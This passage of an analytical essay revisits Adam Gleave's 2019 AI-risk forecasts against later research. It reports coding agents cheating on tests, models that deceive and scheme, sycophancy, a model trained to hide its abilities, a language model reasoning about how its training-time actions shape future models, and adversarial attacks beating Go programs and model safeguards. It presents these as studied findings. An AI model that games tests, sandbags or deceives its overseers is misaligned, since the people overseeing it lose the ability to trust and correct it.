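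That makes the two views consistent but weakens the optimistic one. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are not very strong evidence of neglect, because nobody's safety depended on how they played, and the same developers might be more careful with a product. But if researchers respond mainly to obvious risks, Gleave's trust in them is justified for failures that customers will notice, but not for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm.

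Gleave saw part of this problem himself. Since much of his optimism assumed that AI researchers would solve the problems naturally, he asked whether safety researchers should encourage them, for example by writing position papers or training more graduate students. He wanted somebody to study whether this can change the direction of research. His claim about large effects holds only if a few people can change the field's direction and it wouldn't have changed soon enough without them. If researchers ignore the encouragement, it achieves nothing, and if they would have taken up the problems anyway, it only makes the work happen sooner.

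Shah agreed with most of what Gleave said but had different priorities. He was less worried about robustness and getting information about what humans want, and more worried about how to create an AI that tries to do what people want. The difference matters because a robust system with the wrong goal would reliably pursue that goal. The two problems overlap, though. An inner optimiser that keeps its skills in a new situation but loses its intended goal is failing on unusual inputs, and tests of competence could miss this failure.

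## The evidence he asked for and what has happened since

Bergal asked Gleave in 2019 what concrete evidence would change his mind. He said he would be more worried if someone demonstrated an inner optimiser, if arms races got worse, if AI caused a major catastrophe, or if someone filled the gaps in the arguments for AI risk. He would be less worried if AI researchers took up the relevant problems without prompting, or if AGI turned out to be further away. Carlsmith has since filled some of the gaps in the arguments for AI risk.

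Gleave told AI Impacts that talk of a race between the United States and China made him sad, especially since he saw little direct competition. There is plenty now, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of how Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones, says it is hard to see the race easing soon. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) described several real incidents, including a hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude against 30 organisations, but they fell well short of a major catastrophe.

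### A network that learned to plan

Gleave admitted in 2019 that it was a bit unfair to ask for a demonstration of an inner optimiser, since people expect inner optimisers to cause trouble only in very advanced systems. Six years later, his organisation reported that it had demonstrated an inner optimiser in a very small system.

The system plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small maze until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, without programming it to plan. The network earned a point for each box on a target and ten for finishing, and lost a tenth of a point per step.

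To find out whether the network planned anyway, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict the boxes' future moves from its internal activity. These models predicted at least 90% of the moves 50 steps ahead. The researchers also edited the activity to change the plan, because accurate predictions alone don't show that the network uses it. The network's next action changed to match the edited plan in about 49% of cases, or about 82% if getting a box to go in any one of the other directions counted as a success.

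The network also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. It had apparently learned to do this to get more time to plan. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step while it circled than at other times, and when the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circling disappeared.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of how the network plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each covering the whole board, and 59 of them store planned moves. Wiping the information those channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, because wiping a random 37 of the planning channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network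 draws paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and erases the ones that run into obstacles. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that inner optimisers exist, but how much the network searches depends partly on how search is defined. The 2024 paper had found, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The team later found competition between routes, which is closer to that kind of search, but the network's activity only resembles a score for each move.

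The goal of the planning matters more for alignment. Training penalised every step, but the stored plans don't record their own length, so the network takes whichever route connects first. This is usually the shorter one, but the researchers could exploit this behaviour to make it take the longer of two routes. Its goal therefore differs from the one it was trained on, but harmlessly. Other researchers have trained systems that pursue goals their designers did not want. The Sokoban work shows that a network can learn to plan, but it doesn't show that the network will plan towards something dangerous.

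Gleave had said that evidence of inner optimisers would push him towards thinking the default outcome was definitely bad. He was still optimistic three months after the 2025 paper he co-authored. This seems reasonable, but it means his test was too easy to pass, because learned planning alone was never what made inner optimisers frightening.

A finding about a much larger model comes closer to the frightening part. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from Apollo Research's routine tests in which a Chinese language model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar ones more likely later. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

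A model that wanted to keep a bad goal would need this kind of reasoning to behave well during training and pursue the goal afterwards. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training. As with Sokoban, the ability is present without the harmful goal. But the hard version of the problem requires this ability, and it appeared without anyone trying to produce it.

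### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

One of Gleave's main complaints about the field was that it neglected robustness, though robustness was not on his list. He and his colleagues had already beaten simulated humanoid robots by training opponents to confuse them. Those robots performed worse than people, so they may have been easy to confuse only because they weren't very good.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside the network. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo gets stronger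 the more continuations it explores, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo explored ten million per move.

The attacker is a bad Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins by trapping and capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, a danger an ordinary player would see. Human experts have learned the trick and can beat several superhuman programs with it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

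- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained one won 92% of games. An attacker could still win 56% with KataGo exploring 65,536 continuations per move.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. The last attacker won 90% of games, though only 42% at the highest search setting. A separate attacker, which had seen none of the earlier rounds, won 81% with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
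- They built a new Go program on a different type of network, in case the old type was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

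Still, this weakens the hope that researchers will fix problems as they find them. KataGo's developer responded to the attack within weeks and later added positions from newer attacks to its training, but each time the researchers found another attack that worked, usually a variation on the same ring. DF had worried that people would wrongly believe they had fixed a deceptive system, and here the same thing happened without deception. The developer's effort was small, at well under 1% of KataGo's training games, and nobody's safety depends on a Go program. But the researchers used 18% in the nine-round defence, and that failed too.

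KataGo's failures are failures of competence. It plays to win throughout, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI will have the right goal. They are relevant to AI systems that people may use to judge or supervise other AIs, since another AI could look for their blind spots in the same way.

### Whether researchers took up the problems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good example of researchers turning to relevant problems, as Gleave hoped they would. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This addresses the difficulty he described in 2019, that nobody can write down everything they want as a formula. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT in 2022, and other companies adopted it. Developers have since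 used AI models for much of the judging, which is cheaper.

By 2025 Gleave was using RLHF as his example of how safety techniques should spread. No law requires it, but any developer who didn't use it would be at a disadvantage.

It is less clear that this happened without prompting. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017, several of them because they were worried about safety. AI companies might well have come up with something similar for commercial reasons, but Bergal asked about a world without a safety movement, which nobody can observe. The same doubt applies to the general growth of interest, much of which is the safety movement itself getting bigger and moving into the companies. More than 300 people registered for Gleave's workshop in San Diego, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a study of which training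 pressures make bad traits more common, has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

RLHF also created a problem. People like answers that agree with them, so models trained on their preferences learn to flatter. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of one model because it was too sycophantic. The failure was visible, customers were unhappy, and the company acted quickly, much as Gleave would have predicted. Coding agents that cheat on tests fit his view less well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to stop the cheating and have tried hard to do so, but at the end of 2025 his own engineers still ran into it frequently.

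### How far away AGI is

In 2019 Gleave gave only a 10–20% chance that small variations on existing techniques would lead to AGI, and he thought deep learning was slowing down. The evaluation organisation METR has since found rapid progress. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon rose from a few seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to about an hour for the best model of early 2025, doubling about every seven months. In San Diego, Gleave said that coding agents had gone from solving about 14% of the tasks on a standard software test in March 2024 to 74% in November 2025.

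Whether this counts against the 10–20% depends on what qualifies as a small variation. Today's models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, most of them based on the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017, with vastly more computing power. That seems close to already having the right algorithms and needing a few tricks, but developers have added many tricks. They now train a model on an enormous amount of text, then on human and AI feedback, and then on problems where it is rewarded for good reasoning, a step that became common only after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the designs have changed.

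The forecast was also about AGI, while METR's tasks are mostly software, so the 10–20% may still prove fair. His estimate of roughly 50% for something radically different looks harder to defend, since a typical researcher in 2019 could have learned all the published methods from a PhD thesis without much trouble.

Gleave's later timelines were still fairly long. In September 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Full-Stack AI Safety*, he gave a median of five to seven years for an AI agent that could carry out an entire cyberattack as well as the best human experts. His median for AI that could run a medium-sized company by itself was about 14 years, though he thought five was plausible. He expected AI to stay weak at long, vague tasks such as starting a business, and thought people learn from far less data than AI does. Two months later, in San Diego, he said he was undecided.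 AI agents were completing longer and longer tasks in tests, so he found it plausible that AI would soon match people at any remote job. But he found it just as plausible that those tests were misleading, since AI had made him only modestly more productive.

By his 2019 reasoning, such fast progress should make him more worried, because he thought more time would help people diagnose problems. He also hoped for a different kind of AI, since deep learning is particularly hard to prove anything about. But training on text has largely given AI human concepts, as he had suggested unsupervised learning might. This was one of his minor reasons for optimism, and it has held up better than he expected.

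### His view in 2025 and 2026

In the podcast interview, Gleave said that people had predicted many problems up to ten years earlier, and that he had hoped they wouldn't appear, but now they had. AI systems cheated on tests, and they deceived and schemed, sometimes with a bit of prompting. He thought developers had responded reasonably on the whole, but that everyone had got used to behaviour that would have caused panic five years before.

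Simple training methods such as RLHF had worked surprisingly well, and none of the technical problems looked insurmountable to Gleave. He was most worried that developers would cut corners. He compared this to cryptography, where the algorithms have long been strong but secrets still leak because people make mistakes when using them. FAR.AI had broken through the safeguards on leading models, which he blamed mostly on poor implementation. Developers tended to add safeguards just before releasing a dangerous model, even when they could have foreseen the need.

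The main source of Gleave's optimism in 2019 was doubt about the arguments, because there was so little concrete evidence of a problem. By 2025 there was a good deal of evidence, and his optimism rested instead on how well the solutions were working. The early appearance of deception fits his prediction that many failures would show signs in advance. The muted reaction fits less well with his expectation that people would pay more attention as the problems came nearer.

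He thought trial and error could still fail if a model suddenly behaved in an unexpected way, or if an attempted fix made the problem worse. When FAR.AI trained a model to hide its abilities for an experiment, the model began calling itself "Stein", a name that appeared nowhere in the training data. This was harmless, but he took it as a sign of how little anyone understands these systems. FAR.AI's work on making models less deceptive had produced more honest models under some training conditions and models that were better at deceiving under others. He thought careful developers could get AI safely to human level and probably a little beyond, but he didn't know whether the methods would still work after that, when people can no longer reliably judge the AI's work.

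He also told The Cognitive Revolution about his views on interpretability, which he had not brought up in 2019. He said that ignoring what goes on inside a model would be tying your hands behind your back, but he no longer had much hope of a clean explanation of a whole system. One reason was the Sokoban network. His team understood most of its planning and found it "kind of a mess", even in a network that small. He preferred to use rougher tools on particular questions, such as why a model is reasoning about human minds. That reasoning makes sense when the model is writing a user interface, but should be investigated when it is writing cryptographic code. He was more hopeful about training models to be easier to understand, though he expected this to reduce performance somewhat.

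By March 2026 he was talking more about institutions. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the event, he argued that the main obstacle to coordination was the lack of a shared standard for what makes an AI system safe, without which companies and governments can't hold each other to account. He wanted the field to copy civil and nuclear engineering by using tested rules of thumb, parts that can be checked separately, and thorough tests of the whole system. He thought the field already had tractable tools but was largely failing to use them.

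That fits poorly with his 2019 hope that commercial pressure would solve much of the problem. If useful tools exist and companies don't use them, either the tools cost too much or customers can't tell who uses them. Gleave had suggested the second explanation in San Diego, where he said many people would accept a slightly less capable model that didn't lie about finishing a task, but had no way to compare models. A standard would help them do so.

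### The dispute over whether alignment is nearly solved

Some researchers have become much more optimistic than Gleave. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban papers at FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

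Garriga-Alonso argues that training on human text gives models a good understanding of human values, and that developers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far got better very smoothly. His argument is close to the one Gleave and Shah made in 2019, but is now supported by several years of evidence.

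Transformer accepts much of this but says the hardest part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that the basic methods for such oversight worked better than he expected, but he thinks many of them will stop working once models are far beyond human level.

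The critics have the stronger argument. A system can understand human values without sharing them, and repeated failures help only if people can recognise them. The Go experiments show how hard it can be to tell a real repair from one that only stops the last attack, even in a game where anyone can see who won. Dalrymple's lower estimate would still leave about a one-in-twenty chance of extinction.

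Part of the disagreement is about effort, where Gleave is closer to the critics. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and serious investment could reduce it to 7%. Stuart Russell, Gleave's former supervisor, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.
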